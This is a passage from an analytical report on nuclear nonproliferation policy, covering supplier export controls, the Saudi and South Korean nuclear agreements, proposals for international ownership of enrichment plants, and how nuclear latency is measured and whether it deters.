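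Iraq used similar methods in the 1980s. After inspectors uncovered its secret programme, the suppliers agreed in 1992 to control dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses. These include certain machine tools, strong alloys and vacuum equipment. That year they also made comprehensive safeguards a condition of nuclear supply, so a non-nuclear-weapon state could no longer import a reactor under inspection while keeping other plants closed to inspectors.

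By then Khan was selling as well as buying. His network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and gave Libya a bomb design. It used middlemen in Dubai and had parts made in Malaysia, which was outside the suppliers' group. In October 2003, American and British officials arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

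Export controls were meant to stop governments and companies from selling too much. They worked poorly against a seller who already had the designs and could order parts wherever the rules were weakest.

### From restraint to fixed criteria

One week after Khan's confession, US President George W. Bush proposed a much stricter rule. Suppliers would refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. States that gave up making fuel would have reliable access to it at a reasonable price. Ford defended the plan at the 2005 Review Conference, arguing that Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea had all sought sensitive technology for weapons. More than 170 treaty members had already decided that they didn't need such technology, so in Ford's view they would lose nothing under the rule.

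However, the plan would have permanently divided non-nuclear-weapon states according to what they had built by 2004. Japan could have kept importing enrichment technology, but Canada, which mines uranium and had an equally good record, could not have imported it. Goodman reports that some states suspected an attempt to take away their rights. Even a state that doesn't currently need enrichment can object to promising never to have it. Several suppliers, including Canada, also opposed a ban, and the group spent seven years looking for an alternative.

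In 2011 it replaced the general call for restraint with a list of conditions. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should not authorise a sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer:

- belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it;
- has no serious safeguards breach under consideration by the IAEA's board;
- follows the group's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls;
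- promises the supplier not to use the technology for explosives, to keep it under safeguards permanently and to respect limits on passing it on;
- accepts agreed standards of physical protection and nuclear safety;
- has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", applies other suitable safeguards that the IAEA's board has approved.

The last exception suited Argentina and Brazil, which belong to the group, inspect each other and have not accepted the protocol. A state that meets every condition is eligible to buy, but no supplier is obliged to sell to it. Suppliers may also weigh "any relevant factors" at their own discretion. The guidelines are not legally binding, and changing them requires unanimous consent.

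For enrichment, the supplier should also seek a binding promise that the plant will never produce uranium enriched above 20%. It should avoid handing over the technology for designing and making centrifuges, and should supply the plant in a way that prevents copying. In such a "black box" sale, the supplier installs sealed machines and usually maintains them, while the buyer gets the enriched uranium without learning how to build a centrifuge. Urenco's centrifuges have gone to plants in France and the United States on these terms, but both countries already had nuclear weapons.

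A black-box arrangement does more to keep the technology secret than to stop the host from taking over the plant. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that supports tighter controls, points out that the host's nuclear regulator might need some technical details, and that the host could seize the plant if relations broke down. The host might struggle to repair the machines without the supplier, but a plant built to fuel power reactors has so much capacity that the host might not have to run it for long to make enough material for a weapon.

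### The exemption for India

In September 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the 1992 requirement for comprehensive safeguards. India would never have met that requirement, because it had nuclear weapons and meant to keep making material for them. Instead, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to the IAEA and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

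Supporters argued that the exemption would put more of India's reactors under inspection and bring the country closer to the rules. Critics replied that India was getting civilian trade without renouncing the bomb. Imported fuel could also free India's own uranium for weapons. Both sides had a point, but the greater harm was to the suppliers' claim to apply general rules, since India's market and its value as a partner against China had clearly counted in its favour. China went on selling reactors to Pakistan, arguing that it had agreed to do so before joining the group in 2004.

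In practice, the exemption did not cover sensitive technology. The conditions adopted in 2011 require NPT membership, which keeps India ineligible to receive enrichment and reprocessing plants.

### American agreements and the gold standard

The United States adds its own conditions. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires a country to conclude a co-operation agreement before it can buy American reactors or fuel. These "123 agreements" normally require the partner to keep the material under safeguards and to get American consent before enriching or reprocessing it. They don't usually stop the partner from making fuel with its own uranium and equipment.

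The United Arab Emirates went further in 2009 by promising not to enrich or reprocess. American officials and members of Congress came to call this the "gold standard", and the term often includes the Additional Protocol. The Emirates has since built four South Korean reactors that run on imported fuel. But few countries have copied its promise. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, finds that only two of the 26 American agreements in force meet the standard, those with the Emirates and Taiwan. The Emirates can ask to revise its agreement if the United States gives a neighbour better terms.

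Saudi Arabia may now be that neighbour. Talks with the United States stalled for years because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Additional Protocol or restrictions on making fuel, according to a 2020 government audit quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. In July 2026 the two governments signed an agreement that contains neither condition.

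Under the text of the U.S.-Saudi agreement, which the Arms Control Association reviewed, covered uranium "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study. Enrichment would be limited to 5% at first, but the limit could rise to 20% after a further study. Uranium enriched to 20% can fuel some advanced reactors, but reaching that level takes most of the enrichment work needed for weapon-grade material. The text does not commit the United States to supplying an enrichment plant, and it rules out transferring centrifuge designs. FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) notes that the agreement contains no black-box terms, although officials had reportedly planned them. Two accompanying letters remain secret.

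In place of the Additional Protocol, a separate safeguards agreement would let the IAEA inspect "covered sites", the places where Saudi Arabia works with the United States. Inspectors would have to give 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. The Arms Control Association concludes that they would apparently gain no new right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere, where a secret programme would most likely be.

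A transfer of enrichment technology on these terms would be hard to reconcile with the 2011 conditions. The United States could argue that the special safeguards fall under the "pending this" exception, since the IAEA's board must approve them. But the phrase implies that an Additional Protocol will follow, and Saudi Arabia has refused one. The US government also wrote in its proliferation assessment that the kingdom "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations", which suggests it fails another condition. Neither problem arises until the United States authorises a transfer, and Saudi Arabia could fix both before then.

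The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says that the deal upholds the highest non-proliferation standards and will bring American companies billions of dollars in business. Supporters add that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to Russia or China, which ask for fewer assurances. This argument is reasonable for reactor sales but weaker for enrichment, because Menton finds that neither country has shown much interest in exporting enrichment technology. Russia prefers to sell reactors with fuel supplied for the reactor's lifetime.

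The precedent is more serious because the buyer is Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". But the kingdom has no power reactor yet, and the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, sees no reason to bring enrichment there in the near term. The joint study might just postpone the question of enrichment.

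AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, published on 3 December 2026, predicted that the agreement would take effect later that month. President Trump had insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement does not require this. The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress in November could still make the agreement harder to carry out.

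South Korea is a different kind of customer because it has experience with dozens of reactors, accepts the Additional Protocol and belongs to the suppliers' group. After a summit in October 2025, the United States said in a joint fact sheet that it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian use, consistent with the two countries' 123 agreement and American law. Formal negotiations on the summit's commitments began on 2 June 2026, according to Park's *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (2026). The talks included revising the 123 agreement, which the two governments were still discussing in September, according to The Korea Times' *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (2026). By November, delays in South Korea's promised investments in the United States were holding up the nuclear talks, according to Ji's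 *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (2026).

American consent would remove a legal obstacle to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, but the country would still need to develop the technology or find a supplier. Its civilian case for such plants is much stronger than Saudi Arabia's. But it also has a nuclear-armed neighbour and once had a weapons programme, so the plants would bring it closer to a bomb.

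### Whether controls stop programmes or delay them

Fourteen countries enrich uranium, nine of them nuclear-armed, according to a think-tank count reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After half a century of supplier restraint, only five countries without nuclear weapons enrich uranium. But this low number is a poor measure of how well the controls work, since most countries have never wanted an enrichment plant because buying fuel is cheaper.

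The countries that did want sensitive technology are more informative, and their results vary. South Korea stopped pursuing it. Pakistan lost its French plant but found another route, and Brazil developed centrifuges on its own that were better than anything it got from West Germany. Of the four countries Ford named, North Korea built weapons and Iran built enrichment plants, while Iraq and Libya achieved neither. Libya had bought parts for thousands of centrifuges from Khan but lacked the engineers to make them work, so tighter controls might not have changed the outcome much.

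This record suggests that controls alone mostly delay a determined state, especially once it has a usable centrifuge design. Centrifuge plants are also easier to hide than reactors. Delay is still useful because it gives intelligence agencies more time to find a programme and the state's government more time to change its mind. Brazil's military gave way to a civilian government in 1985, and in 1991 the country agreed with Argentina to open its nuclear plants to inspection. Libya gave up its programme in exchange for better relations with the West.

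Controls seem to stop a programme mainly when the supplier can also withhold something the buyer needs more than the technology, as the United States could with South Korea. But controls are probably more effective than the known cases suggest, since historians can't easily count the governments that never started a programme because they expected to fail.

The controls also become less effective over time. In the preface to Harris (2016), *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, the physicist Robert Rosner writes that high-precision manufacturing tools have become ordinary commercial products. A control list that caught most centrifuge programmes in 1992 therefore catches fewer now, unless suppliers keep adding items that thousands of factories also use for legitimate purposes.

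### The complaint that suppliers are a cartel

Developing countries have long complained that a group of exporters decides what everyone else may buy. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members, and customers outside it have no vote. Some members also sell enriched uranium, so they profit when other countries don't make their own. Developing countries also argue that the treaty makes no distinction between sensitive technology and other nuclear technology.

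Suppliers reply that controls make trade possible. A government will sell a reactor more readily if it trusts that the buyer won't misuse it and that a competitor won't win the contract by asking for fewer safeguards. Under the guidelines, suppliers should also help buyers get nuclear fuel on the open market. Fuel banks also help secure access to fuel by holding reserves for states whose supplies fail.

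Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group compete hard to sell reactors and fuel. The group doesn't set prices or divide up customers, so it is not a cartel in the usual sense. Its membership extends beyond rich countries to Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. The suppliers' argument that a common set of safeguards makes exports easier is probably right for reactors.

The argument that export controls make peaceful nuclear trade possible is much less convincing for enrichment and reprocessing, where the controls exist to prevent most sales. A country that wants its own fuel supply gains little from being told it can buy fuel abroad, particularly if the seller might cut it off during a political dispute. Suppliers can still defend the restriction as a security measure that the treaty allows. That defense would be easier to make if they applied the restriction consistently, but India got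 its exemption from supplier rules without joining the NPT, and Saudi Arabia may get an enrichment plant without the inspections that suppliers expect of others.

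## Putting the sensitive fuel cycle under international ownership

Export controls leave enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce weapon material, with the countries that already have them. An older idea is to have an international body or a group of states own these plants, while individual countries keep their reactors and laboratories. Governments have discussed versions of this since 1946 and have mostly adopted the mildest ones.

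### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written for the US government, set out the first detailed plan. The group that wrote it consisted of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb; three company executives; and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. Lilienthal chaired the group, and Dean Acheson of the State Department chaired the committee above it, so the plan is usually named after both men.

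The group thought that inspecting national plants would fail because it is much harder to detect the misuse of a permitted plant than the existence of a prohibited one. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, all enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the reactors that made plutonium. Only the Authority would be allowed to study nuclear explosives. Any country that built its own enrichment plant would break the rules, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal", and nobody would have to decide whether its programme was peaceful.

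Countries could carry out "safe" activities under licence. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* put radioactive tracers and small research reactors in this category and, with less confidence, power reactors running on specially treated fuel leased from the Authority. It forecast that the Authority's own plants would generate about as much power as all the safe reactors together, as a by-product of making fuel for those reactors.

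The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, because the group did not expect guards to stop a major country from seizing those on its territory. If one country did so, its rivals could take over similar ones on theirs. The plan would therefore have left the major powers with roughly equal latency. A seizure would also unmistakably warn other countries, and the group estimated that the country responsible would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war.

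### The hope of denaturing

The licensed power reactors depended on "denaturing", which means mixing weapon material with another isotope of the same element that ordinary chemistry cannot separate out. Secrecy rules kept the details out of the report, but the usual way to denature uranium is to dilute it with uranium-238, as in today's reactor fuel. For plutonium, the diluting isotope is plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. Its stray neutrons can start the chain reaction too early, so the bomb blows itself apart before releasing most of its energy.

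According to the report, no known method could make an effective weapon from denatured material. A country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan.

On 9 April 1946 the State Department published a more cautious statement by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They explained that denaturing some materials would make weapons much less effective but not impossible. A country would need a separation plant to remove the added isotope. Building and using one might take one to three years, or only months if the country had already built the plant in secret. They also said, correctly, that the original report had never proposed relying on denaturing alone.

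Denaturing works fairly well for uranium, because a state has to enrich the diluted material before it can make a bomb. But some of the added uranium-238 turns into plutonium in the reactor, and denaturing works much less well for plutonium. The United States revealed in 1977 that it had tested a weapon made with such plutonium in 1962 (Jones 2013). The yield was below 20 kilotons. Specialists still disagree about how closely the material resembled plutonium from ordinary power reactors, so the test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even so, IAEA inspectors would treat a country's denatured plutonium almost the same as any other plutonium.

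### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan*, which he announced on 14 June 1946, kept the Authority and most of its powers. The main change was enforcement, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The earlier report had avoided the subject so as not to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted violations to bring "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

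Baruch's reason for this was that a country seizing one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared secretly, and a long Security Council debate could use up much of that time.

The United States would also have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and setting up controls afterwards. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

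Summerscales (2026) suggests in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal version, and calls Baruch's veto clause "onerous". But dropping the clause would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945, before either proposal existed, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would certainly not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

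The United States was also unwilling to give up its bombs first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", citing growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. Even with an agreement, the Authority would have struggled to control the world's uranium, because by the 1950s prospectors had found that the ore was much more common than the planners had assumed.

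### Milder versions since the 1970s

By the 1970s, several countries owned sensitive plants and did not intend to hand them over. US President Jimmy Carter, who had stopped commercial reprocessing at home, wanted other countries to reconsider it too. At his suggestion, more than sixty countries took part in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ran from 1977 to 1980. The participants agreed in advance that its results would not be binding.

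Its working groups compared ways of making, using and reprocessing fuel, and looked for technical changes that would prevent misuse. They found none that would stop a determined government, and concluded that proliferation was mainly a political problem. They saw more promise in supply guarantees and multinational plants. An IAEA committee then spent most of the 1980s trying and failing to agree on principles for guaranteed supply.

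Interest revived after 2002, when Iran's enrichment programme and Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network came to light. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, notes that some non-nuclear-weapon states shared the nuclear powers' concern about the spread of sensitive technology. In 2004 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, appointed experts from 26 countries to study the options. Their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), set out five:

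1. Strengthen the existing market through long-term contracts and government backing.
2. Add international supply guarantees, with the IAEA perhaps running a fuel bank.
3. Persuade owners of existing national plants to convert them to multinational control.
4. Build new plants under joint ownership, especially regional ones.
5. If nuclear power expands greatly, develop a fuel cycle with much stronger multinational arrangements and a larger role for the IAEA.

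The experts agreed to submit the report, but not all of them supported every option. Governments have since acted mainly on the first two options, which leave existing plants with their owners.

| Arrangement | Example | Who gains or keeps latency |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel bank | IAEA store in Kazakhstan | States that already have plants |
| Shared ownership, with the technology kept by one partner | Eurodif | The partner that hosts and runs the plant |
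| Shared ownership and shared technology | Urenco | All the partners |
| International operation | Eurochemic, for reprocessing | The host, which could seize the plant, and any country whose staff learn the technology |

### Fuel banks

Fuel banks protect countries against a politically motivated cut-off. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative offered the IAEA $50 million to start one if governments contributed another $100 million, which they did. The bank opened in 2017 at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan and received its uranium in 2019. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor.

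A country that wants the uranium must show that it cannot buy any elsewhere. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and no unresolved safeguards problem before the IAEA's board. It pays the market price in advance so the agency can refill the store. It does not have to promise never to enrich uranium itself.

Russia keeps a separate reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk in Siberia, which it has paid for and promised to release at the IAEA's request. The IAEA owns the uranium in Kazakhstan, whereas a country drawing on Angarsk would depend on Russia honouring its promise.

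Fuel banks weaken one argument for acquiring more latency, but they do not remove the latency countries already have. Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant, so hosting a fuel bank adds little to its ability to make a bomb. The supply guarantee is incomplete because the banks provide uranium gas, which a manufacturer still has to turn into fuel that fits the customer's reactor.

No country is known to have drawn on either reserve. This might mean that the ordinary market works well, but it does not show that the reserves have dissuaded anyone from enriching uranium. A country that wants the option of a bomb would not give up enrichment in return for a guaranteed fuel supply.

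### Urenco, Eurodif and Iran's share

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco under a treaty signed in 1970. They developed centrifuges together, built plants in all three countries and agreed that major decisions would need the consent of all three governments. Each government can therefore see some of what the others are doing. But the arrangement also gave two non-nuclear-weapon states large enrichment industries, and Khan's centrifuge designs came from it.

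France founded Eurodif with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden in 1973. France hosted the enrichment plant and kept the process secret from the other shareholders, who provided money in return for part of the output. Sweden soon left, and in 1975 Iran acquired an indirect share of about 10%. Iran also lent $1 billion towards building the plant.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the country's nuclear programme and stopped its payments. It later demanded repayment of the loan and its share of the enriched uranium. France settled the financial dispute in 1991 but never delivered the uranium, arguing that Iran had abandoned its contract. Iranian officials have cited the affair ever since as proof that Iran needs its own enrichment plant.

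Iran stopped its payments, so Eurodif is not a clear case of a supplier cheating a reliable customer. Eurodif succeeded in limiting Iran's latency, since Iran's investment brought it neither the technology nor the uranium. But without them, Iran also had no way to enforce its claim when relations broke down. A shareholder without access to the technology is in much the same position as an ordinary customer.

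### International staff and the risk of seizure

Thirteen European countries came closer to full international operation with Eurochemic, a reprocessing plant in Belgium that ran from 1966 to 1974. One of its purposes was to train engineers from the member countries, several of which also pursued their own reprocessing projects. Joint operation therefore helped spread the knowledge that the 1946 plan was meant to keep out of national control.

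An international enrichment plant could avoid spreading centrifuge technology by using sealed machines, as in Urenco's black-box sales. In 2007 Germany proposed building such a plant on land that a host country would place under IAEA administration, but nobody has built it. The host could still seize the site, a risk that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report recognised in 1946.

Their expectation of a year's warning, however, no longer holds for enrichment. By a standard calculation of enrichment work, an international centrifuge plant just big enough to supply one large reactor has the capacity to make one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium in under three weeks, or in about four days from stored uranium already enriched to 4% for reactor fuel. The host would also have to rearrange the machines and build the weapon, which could take much longer. Expelling the international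 staff would still alert other governments, but they would have less time to act. Keeping little enriched uranium at the site would help, as would putting the plant in a country without engineers able to reconfigure it.

### Why states without plants objected

Many developing countries suspected that these schemes, like the Bush administration's 2004 proposal, would permanently divide countries with enrichment plants from everyone else. They also worried that a guarantee would come with political conditions, and that using one would weaken their claim to a right to make fuel later.

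The objections affected votes on the IAEA's board. In 2009 the board approved the Russian reserve by 23 votes to 8, with Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa among those against. The following year it approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions.

Advocates replied that participation was voluntary and that a country with a few reactors would save money by buying enriched uranium. Goodman adds that voluntary supply guarantees can help resolve cases in which a country has broken its safeguards obligations. To answer the charge of discrimination, ElBaradei wanted new sensitive plants to be multinational from the start and existing ones, including those in the nuclear-weapon states, to become multinational later.

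The promise that countries would keep their rights answers the objection to fuel banks, whose rules require nobody to give up enrichment, but not the objection to a scheme that would ban new national plants. Advocates of such a ban need ElBaradei's second step, which would require the nuclear-weapon states to give up control of their own plants, and those states have shown little interest in doing so. The economic argument is sound for most countries, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that fears a fuel cut-off or wants latency for its own sake.

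### A consortium in the Persian Gulf

Iran has several times suggested sharing its enrichment programme. In 2005 its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, offered to share the technology with other Gulf states, according to Responsible Statecraft. In October 2023 Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian negotiator, and the American physicist Frank von Hippel proposed a multinational enrichment consortium. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would help pay for it and hold shares, according to Global Village Space's *Iran offers nuclear partnership to UAE and Saudi Arabia*.

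Iran's foreign minister presented a similar plan to the United States on 11 May 2025, as RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* reports. The plan would reportedly have limited enrichment to 3.67%, the level in the 2015 nuclear deal. Iranian officials argued that the consortium would add oversight beyond the IAEA's and give Arab neighbours a stake in the programme, according to The Week's *Iran proposes regional nuclear consortium with Saudi Arabia, UAE* (2025).

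On 31 May American negotiators reportedly offered a consortium plan of their own. Iran and the United States could both support the idea partly because it did not specify where the plant would be. Omani and Saudi officials discussed an island in the Gulf, so that Iran could say it was still enriching and the United States could say it was not doing so on Iranian soil. Iranian officials planned to ask for an Iranian island, such as Kish or Qeshm, according to The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*.

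If the plant were on an Iranian island such as Kish or Qeshm, Iran would keep its latency, although Saudi and Emirati engineers might notice misuse and would have to leave before Iran could seize the plant openly. On foreign territory, Iran would lose immediate access to the machines, but its engineers would still know how to build more. The host would gain a plant it could seize, and if Iran shared its centrifuge designs, its partners would also move closer to being able to build a bomb. Wherever the plant was, inspectors would need wider access under the agreement to detect a secret plant elsewhere in Iran.

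Nephew and Clawson (2025) observe in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* that negotiators tend to propose a consortium whenever talks about Iranian enrichment stall. In *Time for Iran to make a no-enrichment nuclear deal*, Hecker and Milani (2025) want Iran to stop enriching altogether, arguing that it needs enrichment only to keep open a path to a bomb. Stopping would reduce Iran's latency more than a consortium would, but Iran would have to trust foreign suppliers, and it says its experience with Eurodif is a reason not to.

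Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, before Washington and Tehran had agreed on a consortium. The idea survived the war, and former Iranian vice president Mohammad Javad Zarif promoted regional nuclear co-operation in Hiroshima that November, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. But by mid-2026 the United States said its new deal with Iran would end enrichment, Iran International reported. That would leave no Iranian enrichment programme for neighbouring countries to share.

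## What nuclear latency is, how it is measured and what it does

Export controls and multinational plants are meant to limit nuclear latency, a state's capability to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly, whether or not it intends to. Governments worry about latency mainly because it shortens the time needed to build a bomb. But latency may also matter for states that never build one, because their rivals and allies know they could. Political scientists disagree about whether latency protects a state or endangers it, and they don't fully agree on which states have it.

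### Latency, hedging and breakout

A state is hedging when it builds or keeps latency to have the option of a weapon. Once its leaders decide to build a bomb, the state has a weapons programme, which it may keep secret. Breakout is the move from permitted capability to a weapon.

Spain used its nuclear latency without deciding to build a bomb. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann 2025) recounts that in 1973 the Spanish government gave Henry Kissinger a study indicating that Spain could make one quickly. Fuhrmann interprets this as a request for more American protection. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) lists Spain among five latent states that never had a weapons programme. Both descriptions can be right, since a hedging state has not yet decided to build a bomb. Fuhrmann calls a programme "unrestrained" only if the leadership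 has decided to develop the bomb, has given the work high priority with broad domestic support, and has no intention of turning back.

A state can also become latent without hedging. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, notes that some countries are considering building their own enrichment plants because Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. But Whitlark and Mehta compared many countries and found that rivalries, alliances and economic capacity explained latency better than energy needs did.

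The Strategist's *Nuclear latency and the future strategic environment* argues for defining latency by intent as well as capability, which would help predict who will build a bomb. However, governments disagree about each other's intentions, and a new leader can change a country's intentions much faster than anyone can dismantle a plant. It seems better to define latency by capability and assess intent separately.

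When officials quote a "breakout time", they usually mean the time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb and fitting it to a missile would take more time. How much warning other governments get also depends on when they notice the effort. If a state needs eight weeks to make the material and inspectors detect the effort after three, other governments have five weeks to respond before the material is ready. If the state uses a secret plant instead, which specialists call "sneak-out", other governments may get no warning, however long the work takes.

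### Counting factories, plants or months

Early researchers measured latency by general industrial capacity. In 1984 Stephen Meyer listed ten technical and economic requirements for a weapons programme and found that 34 states met them. He could not count nuclear engineers directly, so he assumed that a state had them if it had run a research reactor for three years. He also assumed that a state had specialists in explosives and electronics if it made or assembled cars and either radios or televisions. Richard Stoll later updated Meyer's list but assumed that any state could buy uranium, and the total rose to 48 states. In 2007 Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke cut the requirements to seven.

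*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) shows that these measures can be badly wrong. In Jo and Gartzke's data for 2001, North Korea fell short on three of the seven requirements, including chemical engineers and nitric acid. Trinidad and Tobago fell short on only two, uranium and research-reactor experience, and so ranked as closer to a bomb. North Korea had already separated plutonium, and tested a weapon five years later.

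Such errors have affected policy arguments. In 2004 the IAEA's ElBaradei said that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how to make nuclear weapons, if they had the material. Greenpeace reported this as a claim that 35 to 40 countries could build them "in several months". Sagan argues that inflated counts also led some scholars to conclude, wrongly, that restricting sensitive technology had failed.

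Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted enrichment and reprocessing plants instead. They searched the 69 countries that had built a research reactor and required at least two independent sources for each plant. For 1939 to 2012, they found 241 plants in 31 countries, ten of which went on to acquire nuclear weapons. The number of operating plants peaked in 1987, at 99 in 22 countries. Whitlark and Mehta later counted 32 latent states, and Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, counted 33.

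Sagan prefers to ask how quickly a government could build a weapon if it chose to. This question is closest to what policymakers want to know, but the answers are uncertain even for a well-studied country such as Japan. A 1999 US intelligence assessment estimated that Japan would need less than a year, while other analysts have suggested two years or less than six months. *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a study from Texas A&M University, estimates the expected time to a deliverable weapon and takes the state's motives into account. Sagan doubts that any single measure can work, because politics affects how fast the technology develops and the technology affects political decisions.

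| Measure | What it counts | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial capacity (Meyer, Stoll, Jo and Gartzke) | Industries, engineers, uranium and reactor experience | 34 states in 1982, or 48 in 1992 on looser rules | Ignores whether a state can make weapon material |
| Sensitive plants (Fuhrmann and Tkach) | Enrichment and reprocessing plants of any size | 31 states at some point from 1939 to 2012 | Treats a laboratory and a factory alike unless researchers separate them |
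| Time (Sagan) | Time from a decision to a weapon | No single list | Relies on estimates of politics and organisation as well as technology |

Counting plants and estimating how long a bomb would take to build can also give different answers. In the early 1980s, Belgium and Argentina could probably have built a bomb about equally fast, according to Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of the 2024 book. Belgium might have finished first. But only Argentina had an active enrichment or reprocessing programme, because the Eurochemic plant in Belgium had closed in 1974. Foreign governments worried about an Argentine bomb and apparently gave no thought to a Belgian one. If latency affects politics through other states' fears, counting plants may predict its effects better than estimating time.

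### What a list of plants leaves out

A plant count can miss weapon material that a state already has. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and shut its enrichment plants in the 1990s, but in 2002 it still held 450 to 600 kg of highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection. It could have used that uranium to build weapons again without first enriching more, the step that the plant count measures.

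Latency also depends on the size of a state's plants. About 40% of the plants in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data were laboratories, and Yugoslavia qualifies as latent although it could separate only small amounts of plutonium. In later work, Fuhrmann therefore calls a state fully latent only if its plants could make enough material for at least one bomb, and partially latent if it works on a smaller scale. By this standard, South Korea, which has done only laboratory work, is much less latent than Japan.

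A plant count also leaves out the work that follows. Building a warhead small enough for a long-range missile is harder than building a first crude device. The state's leaders must also decide to go ahead, and its organisations must be able to carry out the order. Iraq began a crash programme in August 1990 and hoped to have a bomb by April 1991, but never finished one.

These omissions are serious, but leaving out fissile material is more serious. Of 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuge enrichment, only 7 succeeded, and they took an average of 15 years to build a large plant. The United States went from almost no enrichment in December 1941 to a bomb in July 1945, but few governments could repeat an effort on that scale.

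### The argument that latency deters

The idea that a state could deter attack without a finished weapon is fairly old. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their bombs and rely on each other's ability to rebuild them. Fuhrmann applies the idea to today's world, where some states have bombs and others only latency. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state with an enrichment or reprocessing plant could build a bomb fairly soon after deciding to.
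2. A serious attack would give it a strong reason to decide.
3. The attacker would then face a new nuclear-armed enemy, or even a nuclear strike.
4. The attacker could not prevent this by winning quickly or destroying the plants.
5. The state will not build a bomb if others leave it alone.
6. Potential attackers understand all this and hold back.

Fuhrmann describes three forms of the threat. In "deterrence by proliferation", the state threatens only to acquire a bomb. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, did this in 1961, promising to get nuclear weapons "at any costs" if Israel built them. In "deterrence by delayed attack", the state threatens to build a bomb during a war and use it. In "deterrence by doubt", the state lets others suspect that it already has one. The commander of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War feared that Iraq had a bomb, but the coalition attacked anyway.

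The fourth premise fails if the attacker can conquer the country before it finishes a bomb. Fuhrmann concedes that latency is little use against a fast invasion unless the state is within days of having a weapon. The second premise fails when the stakes are low. For example, nobody expected Japan to build a bomb in response to Russian military planes briefly entering its airspace in 2006.

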